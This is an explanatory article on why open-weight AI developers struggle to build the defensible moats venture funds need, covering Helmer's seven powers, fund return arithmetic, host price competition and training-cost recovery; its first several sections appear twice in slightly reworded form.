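# Open-source AI and venture investors' demand for defensible moats

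## What is a moat, and why do venture investors want one?

A moat is a lasting advantage that lets a company keep its customers and charge more than its costs while rivals try to copy it. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young private companies and hope to sell them years later at a large profit, routinely ask founders what their moat is. Founders of open-source AI companies find the question unusually hard. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers a developer gets by training the model on very large amounts of data. Training is expensive, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone else can run the model without paying for the training.

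"Open-source AI" loosely means any model whose weights people can download, also called an open-weight model. Under the strict definition, the developer must release much more, including the training code and a description of the data. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's products or paid interface.

### Seven kinds of moat

The investor Warren Buffett did much to popularize the term "moat". In his 2007 letter to the shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company he then ran, he wrote that competitors will repeatedly attack any business "castle" that earns high returns, so a great business needs a durable barrier, such as the lowest costs in its industry or a powerful brand. He also ruled out industries prone to rapid change, reasoning that a company that must keep rebuilding its moat does not really have one. Few AI companies would pass that test,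 but venture investors, who seek out fast-changing industries, use the term more loosely.

The strategist Hamilton Helmer defined the idea more exactly in *7 Powers* (2016). What he calls "Power" requires both a benefit, which raises prices or lowers costs, and a barrier, which stops competitors from copying the benefit. A reader's notes on the book, *Seven Powers Hamilton Helmer* (2019), record the advice to look at the barrier first. Benefits are common, since every major cost-cutting programme produces one, but barriers are rare. Power is also relative to each competitor, including those yet to enter the market, since one capable rival can be enough to drive down the leader's margins.

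Helmer lists seven kinds. The descriptions below follow those notes and a second summary, *7 Powers Hamilton Helmer*. Most of the software examples are not Helmer's.

| Kind | Advantage | What holds rivals back | Software example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale economies | Cost per customer falls as the company grows | The leader can match any price cut more cheaply | Amazon Web Services spreads its data centres and engineering over a very large customer base |
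| Network economies | Each new user makes the product worth more to the others | A rival would have to pay people to join an emptier network | LinkedIn, where recruiters go because professionals list themselves there |
| Counter-positioning | A new business model with lower costs or better prices | An incumbent that copied it would damage its existing sales | A free open-source database competing with Oracle's paid licences |
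| Switching costs | Existing customers accept higher prices | Leaving means rebuilding work around another product | Snowflake, a data service embedded in its customers' data pipelines |
| Branding | Buyers pay more for an objectively identical product | Reputation takes years to build | Salesforce's standing among buyers of customer-management software |
| Cornered resource | Preferential access to a valuable asset | Others cannot get the asset on the same terms | Google's exclusive licence to Stanford University's patent on PageRank, its original search method |
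| Process power | Lower costs or a better product, from the way a company works | Only a long commitment can match it | Microsoft's decades of practice in keeping old programs running on new versions of Windows |

Some of these lend themselves to measurement. For scale economies, Helmer asks what profit margin the leader would earn at a price that leaves the follower with no profit at all. If both companies must bear a fixed cost C, the answer is:

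leader's margin = (C ÷ leader's sales) × (leader's sales ÷ follower's sales − 1)

Suppose two companies each have a fixed cost of $100 million, and the leader has sales of $500 million while the follower has $200 million. The fixed cost is 20% of the leader's sales and 50% of the follower's, so at a price where the follower only breaks even, the leader earns a 30% margin. If the two had equal sales, neither would earn a margin at that price, however large the fixed cost. Training a model is this kind of fixed cost, provided each rival has to pay for its own.

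Giving a product away might create a moat through counter-positioning. A company that sells access to a closed model would hurt its own sales if it responded to a free rival by releasing its weights too. But Helmer doesn't count a new business model as counter-positioning if it would earn a poor return on its own. In that case, the incumbent stays away because the business is unattractive, and the newcomer has gained nothing worth protecting. An open developer therefore needs a way to earn money from its release before it can benefit from closed rivals' reluctance to do the same.

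*What If There Is No Moat Yet?*, by the venture investor Tunguz (2026), sorts Helmer's list by when a company acquires each moat. "Leading" moats, such as a new technical architecture or a private dataset, exist when the company is founded. "Lagging" moats, such as brand and switching costs, come from years of selling. Tunguz argues that companies making applications can start without a moat and earn one, as Salesforce did against a competitor with better technology. Infrastructure companies, in this account, need a leading moat to get started because they require more research and capital. The evidence is a handful of well-known successes, which shows that companies can develop moats late but not how often they do. Still, a company that trains its own models looks much more like the infrastructure case, and its model is the obvious moat to present to investors.

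### How a venture fund earns its return

A venture fund raises a fixed sum from outside backers such as pension funds and university endowments, and spends it on shares in a few dozen companies. It gets most of its money back only at an "exit", when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. In *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, Kyle Stanford (2025) estimates that around 80% of investments return no more than the money invested, and under 5% return twenty times or more. A fund can lose only what it invested in a company, but its possible gain has no fixed limit, so the returns from a very small number of companies end up making up for the rest.

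For example, a hypothetical $400 million fund that aims to return three times its money needs $1.2 billion. If it owns 10% of a company at exit, that company would have to be worth $12 billion to supply the whole sum.

Even with returns from its other investments, a fund can still need one very large exit. Suppose the fund, ignoring fees, puts $10 million into each of forty companies. Thirty-two return half the money, for $160 million, and seven triple it, for $210 million. That makes $370 million, less than the fund started with, so the fortieth company has to produce $830 million for the total to reach $1.2 billion. With a 10% stake, that requires an exit of $8.3 billion.

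Exits of this size are rare. In *The Myth of the VC Power Law*, Nada (2026) counted about 27 exits above $10 billion among US venture-backed companies from 2016 through 2025, against 342 between $1 billion and $10 billion and roughly 1,500 between $100 million and $1 billion. The 10% stake is also somewhat generous. By Nada's reading of stock-market filings, a lead investor that keeps buying in later rounds typically holds 8% to 10% when the company lists, and the average fund holds 5% to 7%. With a 6% stake, the fund in this example would need a $20 billion exit.

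The essay argues for keeping funds small, as Nada's own firm does. An 8% share of a $1 billion exit is worth $80 million, which is 1.6 times the size of a $50 million fund but only 0.08 times the size of a $1 billion fund. This arithmetic holds whether or not one accepts the essay's argument, and it matters for open-source AI because a company that is far too small for one investor may suit another very well.

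Larger stakes also reduce the exit size a fund needs. In *How to Align Founder and VC Incentives*, Tunguz calculates that a $500 million fund with the same threefold target needs an average exit of $400 million if fifteen of its fifty investments succeed and it owns 25% of each company. With 10% stakes, the required average rises to $1 billion.

Most funds miss the threefold return they aim for. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* draws on the records of 2,906 funds that use Carta's software. At the end of 2025, the median fund started in 2019 was worth 1.33 times the money paid in, counting both cash returned and shares still held. A fund from that year needed 3.01 times to reach the top tenth. These funds still hold many unsold companies, so the figures will change.

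### Why thin margins do not fit

Buyers at an exit pay for profits they expect in the future, and this is where the moat enters the arithmetic. Helmer writes the value of a business as a product of four terms:

value = M₀ × g × s × m

Here M₀ is the present size of the market, g a factor for its future growth, s the company's long-run market share, and m its long-run margin above what it needs to cover the cost of its capital. Competition pushes m towards zero, and once m is zero the size of the market no longer matters. How long the margin lasts also matters. Helmer estimates that the next three years account for only about 15% of the value of a company growing at 10% a year, so a good margin that lasts three years is worth little to a buyer.

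Two more invented companies each have $1 billion in yearly revenue and are equally useful to their customers. One has a moat and keeps 25% of revenue as profit, while the other sells something that several competitors also offer and keeps 3%. If buyers pay 25 times yearly profit for both, the first is worth $6.25 billion and the second $750 million. A 10% stake in the first covers more than half of what the $400 million fund needs, and the same stake in the second covers about 6%. The second company would need $16 billion in revenue to reach a $12 billion exit. Real buyers would probably pay less than 25 times profit for it, because a competitor could take away its profits next year.

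Such a company may suit an owner who wants a modest income or a bank that wants interest on a loan, but it does not suit a fund that expects to lose money on most of its other investments.

Investors also consider things other than moats. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, who rated the management team as somewhat more important than business characteristics such as product or technology. A strong team can raise money before it has a moat. The survey concerns how investors choose companies, but the exit price still depends on what the company can earn.

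### What each degree of openness gives away

Openness in AI is a matter of degree. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) represents it as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every component is public and use is unrestricted. In the model, a developer that moves up the scale loses some direct revenue because it can no longer charge for use, but gains indirect benefits such as reputation. Four positions on the scale cover most cases.

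| Degree | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface only | The model's output, for a fee | Weights, code, data and control of the price | Anthropic's Opus models |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with limits on some uses, often commercial ones | The legal right to refuse those uses; usually the training data and code | Meta's Llama; Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
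| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, and the right to modify and sell them | Usually the training data and code | The 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max |
| Full release | Weights, training code and detailed information about the data | Staff, reputation and a head start | Pythia, OLMo, Amber |

*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists several ways that developers of closed models earn money: fees per token (the unit of text sellers use to price usage), subscriptions, and charges for adapting a model to a customer's needs.

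## What is a moat, and why do venture investors want one?

A moat is a lasting advantage that lets a company keep its customers and charge more than its costs while rivals try to copy it. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young private companies and hope to sell them years later at a large profit, routinely ask founders what their moat is. Founders of open-source AI companies find the question unusually hard. An AI model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers set by expensive training on very large amounts of data. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone else can run the model without paying for the training.

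In its loose sense, "open-source AI" means any model whose weights people can download, also called an open-weight model. The strict definition requires the developer to release much more, including the training code and a description of the data. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's products or paid interface.

### Seven kinds of moat

The investor Warren Buffett did much to popularize the term "moat". In his 2007 letter to shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company he then ran, he wrote that competitors will repeatedly attack any business "castle" that earns high returns, so a great business needs a durable barrier, such as the lowest costs in its industry or a powerful brand. He also ruled out industries prone to rapid change, reasoning that a company that must keep rebuilding its moat does not really have one. Few AI companies would meet that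 standard. Venture investors, who seek out fast-changing industries, use the term more broadly.

The strategist Hamilton Helmer defined the idea more precisely in *7 Powers* (2016). His "Power" combines a benefit, which raises prices or lowers costs, with a barrier, which stops competitors from eroding that benefit by copying it. *Seven Powers Hamilton Helmer* (2019), a reader's notes on the book, recommends looking at the barrier first, because barriers are rare while every major cost-cutting programme produces a benefit. Power is also relative to each competitor, including those that have not yet entered the market, and a single capable rival can be enough to drive down the leader's margins.

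Helmer counts seven kinds of moat. The descriptions below follow those notes and a second summary, *7 Powers Hamilton Helmer*. Most of the software examples are not Helmer's.

| Kind | Advantage | What holds rivals back | Software example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale economies | Cost per customer falls as the company grows | The leader can match any price cut more cheaply | Amazon Web Services spreads its data centres and engineering over a very large customer base |
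| Network economies | Each new user makes the product worth more to the others | A rival would have to pay people to join an emptier network | LinkedIn, where recruiters go because professionals list themselves there |
| Counter-positioning | A new business model with lower costs or better prices | An incumbent that copied it would damage its existing sales | A free open-source database competing with Oracle's paid licences |
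| Switching costs | Existing customers accept higher prices | Leaving means rebuilding work around another product | Snowflake, a data service embedded in its customers' data pipelines |
| Branding | Buyers pay more for an objectively identical product | Reputation takes years to build | Salesforce's standing among buyers of customer-management software |
| Cornered resource | Preferential access to a valuable asset | Others cannot get the asset on the same terms | Google's exclusive licence to Stanford University's patent on PageRank, its original search method |
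| Process power | Lower costs or a better product, from the way a company works | Only a long commitment can match it | Microsoft's decades of practice in keeping old programs running on new versions of Windows |

Some of these lend themselves to measurement. For scale economies, Helmer asks what profit margin the leader would earn at a price that leaves the follower with no profit at all. If both companies must bear a fixed cost C, the answer is:

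leader's margin = (C ÷ leader's sales) × (leader's sales ÷ follower's sales − 1)

Suppose two companies each have a fixed cost of $100 million, and the leader has sales of $500 million while the follower has $200 million. At a price where the follower only breaks even, the leader's margin is 30%. This is the fixed cost as a share of the leader's sales (0.2) multiplied by the leader's extra sales as a share of the follower's sales (1.5). If the two companies sell the same amount, the margin is zero, however large the fixed cost. Training a model is this kind of fixed cost, provided that each rival has to pay for its own.

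Giving a product away might create a moat through counter-positioning. A company that sells access to a closed model would hurt its own sales if it answered a free rival by releasing its weights too. But Helmer doesn't count a new business model as counter-positioning if it would earn a poor return on its own. The incumbent then stays away because the business is unattractive, and the newcomer has nothing worth protecting. Closed rivals' reluctance therefore helps an open developer only if it can earn money from its release.

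*What If There Is No Moat Yet?* (Tunguz, 2026), by a venture investor, sorts Helmer's list by timing. "Leading" moats, such as a new technical architecture or a private dataset, exist from the day the company starts, while "lagging" moats, such as brand and switching costs, come from years of selling. Tunguz argues that application companies can start without a moat and build one later, as Salesforce did against a competitor with better technology, but that infrastructure companies need a leading moat to start because they require more research and capital. The evidence is a handful of well-known successes, which shows that late moats are possible but not how often companies build them. Still, a company that trains its own models looks much more like Tunguz's infrastructure case, and the model itself is the obvious moat for it to offer investors.

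### How a venture fund earns its return

A venture fund raises a fixed sum from outside backers, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in a few dozen companies. It gets most of its money back only at an "exit", when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. In *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, Kyle Stanford (2025) estimated that around 80% of investments return no more than the money invested, and under 5% return twenty times or more. A fund can lose only what it invested in a company, but its possible gain has no fixed limit, so a very small number of successes make up for the other investments.

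A hypothetical $400 million fund that aims to return three times its money needs $1.2 billion. If it owns 10% of a company at exit, that company would have to be worth $12 billion to supply the whole sum.

The other investments may not return the money the fund started with. Suppose the fund, ignoring fees, puts $10 million into each of forty companies. Thirty-two return half the money, for $160 million, and seven triple it, for $210 million. That makes $370 million, less than the fund invested. To reach $1.2 billion, the fund needs $830 million from the fortieth company. With a 10% stake, that requires an exit of $8.3 billion.

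Exits of this size are rare. Nada (2026), in *The Myth of the VC Power Law*, counted about 27 above $10 billion among US venture-backed companies from 2016 through 2025, against 342 between $1 billion and $10 billion and roughly 1,500 between $100 million and $1 billion. The 10% stake is also somewhat generous. Nada reads stock-market filings as showing that a lead investor that keeps buying in later rounds typically holds 8% to 10% when the company lists, while the average fund holds 5% to 7%. With a 6% stake, the invented fund would need a $20 billion exit.

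Nada's own firm keeps its funds small, and the essay promotes that approach. An 8% share of a $1 billion exit repays a $50 million fund 1.6 times over and a $1 billion fund only 0.08 times. The arithmetic holds whether or not one accepts the case for small funds, and it matters for open-source AI because a company far too small for a large fund may suit a small one very well.

Larger stakes also reduce the exit size a fund needs. In *How to Align Founder and VC Incentives*, Tunguz calculated that a $500 million fund with the same threefold target needs an average exit of only $400 million if fifteen of its fifty investments succeed and it holds 25% of each. With 10% stakes, the required average rises to $1 billion.

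Most funds miss the target of a threefold return. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* draws on 2,906 funds that use Carta's software. Among those started in 2019, the median fund at the end of 2025 was worth 1.33 times the money paid in, counting both cash returned and shares still held, and a fund needed 3.01 times to reach the top tenth. Those funds still hold many unsold companies, so the numbers will change.

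### Why thin margins do not fit

Buyers at an exit pay for profits they expect in the future, and this is where the moat enters the arithmetic. Helmer writes the value of a business as a product of four terms:

value = M₀ × g × s × m

Here M₀ is the current market size, g its future growth factor, s the company's long-run market share, and m its long-run margin above what it needs to cover the cost of its capital. Competition pushes m towards zero, and once m is zero, market size no longer matters. Helmer also estimates that the next three years account for only about 15% of the value of a company growing at 10% a year, so a good margin that lasts three years is worth little to a buyer.

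Two more invented companies each have $1 billion in yearly revenue and are equally useful to their customers. One has a moat and keeps 25% of revenue as profit. The other sells something that several competitors also offer, and keeps 3%. If buyers pay 25 times yearly profit for both, the first is worth $6.25 billion and the second $750 million. A 10% stake in the first covers more than half of what the $400 million fund needs. The same stake in the second covers about 6%, and that company would need $16 billion in revenue to reach a $12 billion exit. Real buyers would probably value the second company even lower, since they pay less for profits that a competitor could take away next year.

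Such a company may be a good business for an owner who wants a steady income, or for a bank that wants interest on a loan, but it does not suit a fund that expects to lose money on most of its other investments.

Investors also consider factors other than a moat. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, who rated the management team as somewhat more important than business characteristics such as product or technology. A strong team can raise money before it has a moat, but the exit price still depends on what the company can go on to earn.

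### What each degree of openness gives away

Openness in AI is a matter of degree. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) represents it as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every component is public and use is unrestricted. In the paper's model, a developer that moves up the scale loses part of its direct revenue, because it can no longer charge for use, but gains indirect benefits such as reputation. Four positions on the scale cover most cases.

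| Degree | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface only | The model's output, for a fee | Weights, code, data and control of the price | Anthropic's Opus models |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with limits on some uses, often commercial ones | The legal right to refuse those uses; usually the training data and code | Meta's Llama; Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
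| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, and the right to modify and sell them | Usually the training data and code | The 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max |
| Full release | Weights, training code and detailed information about the data | Staff, reputation and a head start | Pythia, OLMo, Amber |

Developers of closed models can charge per text token (the unit of text used for pricing), sell subscriptions, and charge for adapting a model to a customer's needs, according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*. Developers also release some models more openly than others. Alibaba put the smaller Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence and kept commercial restrictions on the much larger version, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk.

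The strict sense of open-source AI belongs in the table's last row. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must also supply three things needed to modify it: the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that cannot be shared may be withheld, but the developer must still describe it. The developer must also explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered all the training data, and list where others can get any that is public or for sale.

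A commercial developer gives up the most by meeting the data information requirement. In Helmer's terms, a developer that publishes only its weights gives up the product but keeps some of its process power, and perhaps a cornered resource if its data is exclusive. If it also published the recipe, it would lose those advantages too.

Well-known developers do not go that far. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for the September edition of *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none included the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. The report's chart mixes two standards, because the ten criteria printed beside it come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which does not cover training data, but the finding about recipes still stands. It applies only to prominent releases, and some models do meet the AI definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025)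 name Pythia, OLMo and Amber, and list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the systems that fall short. Mozilla also points to a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Pythia and OLMo come from non-profit research groups, which do not have to produce an exit for investors.

A permissive licence can make a model look like open-source AI when it is not. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first edition carry licences the Initiative has approved, but that this does not make them open-source AI.

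### How open-source software companies earned money

Software companies faced an earlier version of this problem. In *The New Moats*, the venture investor Chen (2017, revised 2023) argued that open source has historically reduced the value of whichever layer of technology it reaches and moved that value to neighbouring layers. The companies that did well sold something in one of those neighbouring layers.

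Red Hat, founded in 1993, is the best-known example of an open-source company with a moat. It sold yearly subscriptions to its own version of Linux, a free operating system. Volunteers used Red Hat's published source code to build nearly identical free copies. Large companies still paid Red Hat for tested updates, security fixes, help when a server failed, and the assurance that other vendors had certified their products to work with its software. Its moat was its brand and switching costs rather than its code. IBM bought the company in 2019 for about $34 billion.

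Other companies charged for extra features. GitLab, for example, gives away a basic version of its tool for managing software projects and sells additions that large organisations want. MongoDB offers managed hosting, so customers can run its database themselves or pay MongoDB to run it for them. Because cloud providers could offer hosting too, several software companies tightened their licences.

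Thousands of volunteers and many companies share the work of writing Linux, so Red Hat never had to recover the full cost. But one developer usually pays to train an AI model. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, as saying "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Venture funds need companies whose profits rivals cannot compete away, but a developer that releases its model openly gives those rivals the asset it spent the most to create. Popularity alone does not make up for this. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the text tokens that passed through the developer platform Vercel but accounted for less than 4% of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

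## Why does releasing a model's weights weaken its maker's position?

An AI developer pays for training once, before the first sale, and for inference (running the trained model) every time someone uses it. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can try to set a price that covers both costs, though competition from rival models limits what it can charge. If it publishes the weights, other sellers of the same model pay only for inference.

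### Competition among hosts

Companies that sell hosted access run a model on their own servers and usually charge per million text tokens. Many are independent hosts, which sell access to open models that other companies trained.

The number of hosts grew from 27 in early 2025 to 90 near the end of the year, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Most of the paper's data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models through one account. Some open models had more than 20 hosts. Since every host can use the same weights, hosts compete on price, speed and reliability, and some offer popular models at a steep discount or for free. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores on standard tests.

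Competition among hosts may not fully explain that gap. Closed models still handled more than 70% of the text tokens on OpenRouter, so many buyers paid far more for something the test scores do not measure.

Hosts of the same open model can charge very different prices, although in the simplest account they would undercut one another until the price equalled the cost of inference. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open models. The most expensive host of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, while for one Mistral model the gap was only 1.5 times. List prices rarely changed during the 43-day study. In larger tests, more expensive hosts were consistently faster but not reliably more accurate or more often available. On multi-step maths problems, hosts of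 the larger Llama 3.3 70B got between 40% and 75% of the answers right, though all of them advertised the same model.

A host can therefore charge extra for speed, and perhaps for assurance that it runs the model properly. The model's maker may have an edge on assurance, since customers have some reason to trust it with its own model. But a host's speed comes from its equipment and software, whether or not it trained the model.

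The maker also has little time as the model's only seller. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish a model's weights 10 to 14 days after releasing the model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all.

On Vercel, the open-weight share of text tokens almost doubled between June and August 2026, to 56%, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. But open-weight models took only 14% of estimated spending in August. By those figures, the average text token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model, though some of the difference probably reflects harder tasks going to more expensive models. The developers of the open-weight models also received less than the 14% that customers spent on them.

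### Recovering the cost of training

Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train a model, and inference costs $1.00 per million text tokens. Its sales pay for training only through the difference between the price and the inference cost:

text tokens needed, in millions = training cost ÷ (price − inference cost)

| Price per million text tokens | Left after inference | Text tokens needed to recover training | Per month, over two years | Per month, over six months |
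|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.00 | 100 trillion | 4 trillion | 17 trillion |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 200 trillion | 8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| $1.10 | $0.10 | 1,000 trillion | 42 trillion | 167 trillion |
| $1.00 | Nothing | No amount is enough | | |

If the developer's inference cost is $1.00, a 27% price cut from $1.50 to $1.10 reduces its margin from $0.50 to $0.10, so it needs five times the sales to recover the cost of training the model. An independent host with the same inference cost has no training cost to recover and makes money at $1.10 from its first sale. A more efficient host that can run the model for $0.80 could charge $1.00, and the developer would earn nothing by matching that price.

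Lower prices attract more use, but far less than five times as much. Demirer and colleagues preliminarily estimate that a 1% cut in one host's price raises use of the model at that host by slightly more than 1%. At that rate, the cut to $1.10 would increase sales by roughly 40%. Some of that increase would come from customers leaving other hosts of the same model, so total use of the model would probably grow by less.

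The problem is worse if the model has a short useful life. If the developer sells 20 trillion text tokens a month at $1.50 per million, it has $10 million a month left after inference and recovers its training cost in ten months. If its customers switch to a better model after six months, it has recovered $60 million and is $40 million short. At $1.10 per million, it would have recovered only $12 million.

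Six months is a realistic figure. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually led for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had just 20% of the market four months earlier and did not exist ten months earlier. The replacement often comes from the same developer. The Chinese company Zhipu released its open GLM-5 model in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, according to the timeline in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026).

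Closed models also age quickly, so openness is not the cause of models' short lives. In *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit, meaning revenue less the cost of inference, during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. Some of that work will have helped later models, so the shortfall overstates the loss on GPT-5. But because nobody could sell GPT-5 without OpenAI's permission, OpenAI had some gross profit to set against its costs.

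### How models differ from open-source software

The investor Michael Dempsey argued in *Open Source AI Business Models & Brand Moats* that open AI developers would find it harder than software companies did to make money from something they give away. He wrote it when Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was still a current model.

Dempsey first argues that an AI developer must spend heavily before it has anything to release. He assumed that each model would cost at least $100,000 to $1 million, and that staying among the leading open developers would cost between $1 million and tens of millions. Those sums look small in 2026, which strengthens his point.

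Open models also have few outside contributors of the kind Linux has. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send the fix back, and everyone's copy improves. People who adapt an open model usually publish a separate version of it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 150,000 such derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026 (cited in Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). These versions make Qwen more useful and better known, but they don't fund Alibaba's next training run.

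Red Hat could sell yearly subscriptions because its customers kept the same operating system for a long time and needed someone to maintain it. Dempsey expected open models to become outdated and customers to replace them, since software that calls one model can often call another with little change. A company has little reason to buy years of support for a model it will replace within months.

Dempsey was optimistic about open models in general but doubted that the companies training them would win at scale, and he invited readers to prove him wrong. He thought these companies might do better by selling tools around their models or building custom models for large organisations and governments.

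Models also differ from other software in the cost of inference. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing, while every answer from a model uses chips and electricity. The contrast is weaker for software companies that sell hosting, such as MongoDB, because they pay for servers too, but running a database generally takes much less computing power than running a large model.

In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model, Bhatia, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, wrote that open-weight developers do not earn significant sums from support, services and enterprise editions the way Red Hat did. They depend mainly on hosting, and that work "will flow to whoever can operate the inference infrastructure most efficiently", which is usually not the developer. Price data from He et al. suggest that efficiency is not the only factor, since slower, cheaper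 hosts have not driven out faster, more expensive ones. Some customers choose speed over the lowest price. A developer could also be the most efficient host of its own model, but determining whether any are would require looking at actual margins.

### Who profits when copying is easy

*Profiting from Technological Innovation*, a 1986 paper by the economist David Teece, addresses the general problem of why inventors so often earn less from an invention than their imitators or suppliers do. Part of his answer is how easily others can copy the invention, which depends on the technology and on legal protection. The other part is who owns what he called complementary assets, the other things a customer needs in order to use the invention, such as manufacturing, distribution and servicing. When copying is easy, the profit tends to go to the owners of those assets.

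One of his cases is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s. Hospitals also needed training and servicing, and General Electric was already a large supplier of medical equipment. EMI lost its lead within a few years and later left the business.

A developer that publishes its model's weights makes the model as easy as possible to copy, unless a licence limits what hosts may do. Customers still need computing capacity, security, data storage and a supplier they trust, and other companies can already offer most of these. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the weights later that month, which would allow companies with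 more capacity to serve the customers it could not.

Chip makers gain as well. Semafor reported in *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) that running the most capable version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars. Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, would also benefit, because a business that moved entirely to open models would still need somewhere to run them. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in the venture firm Wing's *Kimi*, argues that lower margins for model developers are good for every other part of the industry, from power suppliers to software companies.

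Teece's paper also gives a reason for caution about these winners. He separated generic assets, which suit many products, from specialised ones, which fit a particular innovation. An inventor can usually rent generic assets at a competitive price, so not owning them does little harm. Computing capacity is mostly generic, since servers that run Kimi can also run Qwen. Its owners were in a strong position in July 2026 because capacity was scarce. If supply catches up with demand, competition should reduce their profits too and leave customers with more of the benefit.

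Cheap open models also limit what closed developers can charge. The analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that they can do this without winning a large market share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to two Chinese open models, concludes that the competitive pressure falls mainly on models rather than on the services around them. A company that depends heavily on income from its models could lose its margins before it has built a moat in distribution, private data or customer relationships. Weakening rivals this way may be worth the cost of a release for a developer with other products to sell, but a developer with nothing else to sell also damages its own market.

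Matt Garman made his remark about not giving away something that cost billions during a question session with analysts at Amazon Web Services' re:Invent conference in 2025. theCUBE Research's *Matt Garman's AMA Reveals Insights Missing from his re:Invent 2025 Keynote* gives a second account of the session, in which Garman saw only a limited business model for open-weight models in their present form and said that someone would eventually have to charge. Amazon has interests on both sides. It owns complementary assets and earns money by hosting open models, but it has also invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. Garman's doubt is still a serious one for companies that host open models, because they need someone to keep paying for new ones.

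### When a customer stays with an open model

Openness helps rivals, but it also makes a model easier for customers to build on, and customers who have learned to work with one model may be reluctant to start again with another. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues study both effects in a mathematical model that uses illustrative numbers and no market data.

The model has an incumbent developer, a deployer, an entrant and many users. The deployer adapts an AI model and builds a product on it, such as a coding assistant. The entrant's rival AI model arrives only in the second of two periods.

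In the first period the incumbent chooses a fee, w₁, for each unit of use. It has two to choose from, a high fee and a low one. It also chooses how open to be, from zero up to some maximum. Openness, η₁, stands for anything that makes the AI model easier to adapt, including access to weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting it. More effort makes a better product, and users use the product in proportion to its quality, so Q₁ also measures use. The deployer earns θ per unit of use, and its adaptation cost is c × Q₁² ÷ (1 + η₁). The effort that earns it the most is:

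Q₁ = (1 + η₁) × (θ − w₁) ÷ 2c

A lower fee and greater openness therefore both increase use.

In the second period the deployer can stay or switch. Both developers now charge the low fee and are as open as possible, so the choice depends on what happened earlier. The deployer's experience with the incumbent's AI model divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. The incumbent's earlier openness divides the cost of switching by 1 + η₁, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations with the rival. The deployer stays if:

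kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Provided the deployer's decision to stay or leave does not change, more openness never lowers the incumbent's profit, since it increases use. The danger is that it tips the deployer into leaving. That reduces the incumbent's problem to a choice among three strategies:

- **Harvest.** Charge the high fee, be fully open, and let the deployer leave in the second period.
- **Defend.** Charge the high fee, and limit openness to the most that will still keep the deployer.
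- **Dominate.** Charge the low fee, which encourages use and learning. The incumbent can then be more open than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

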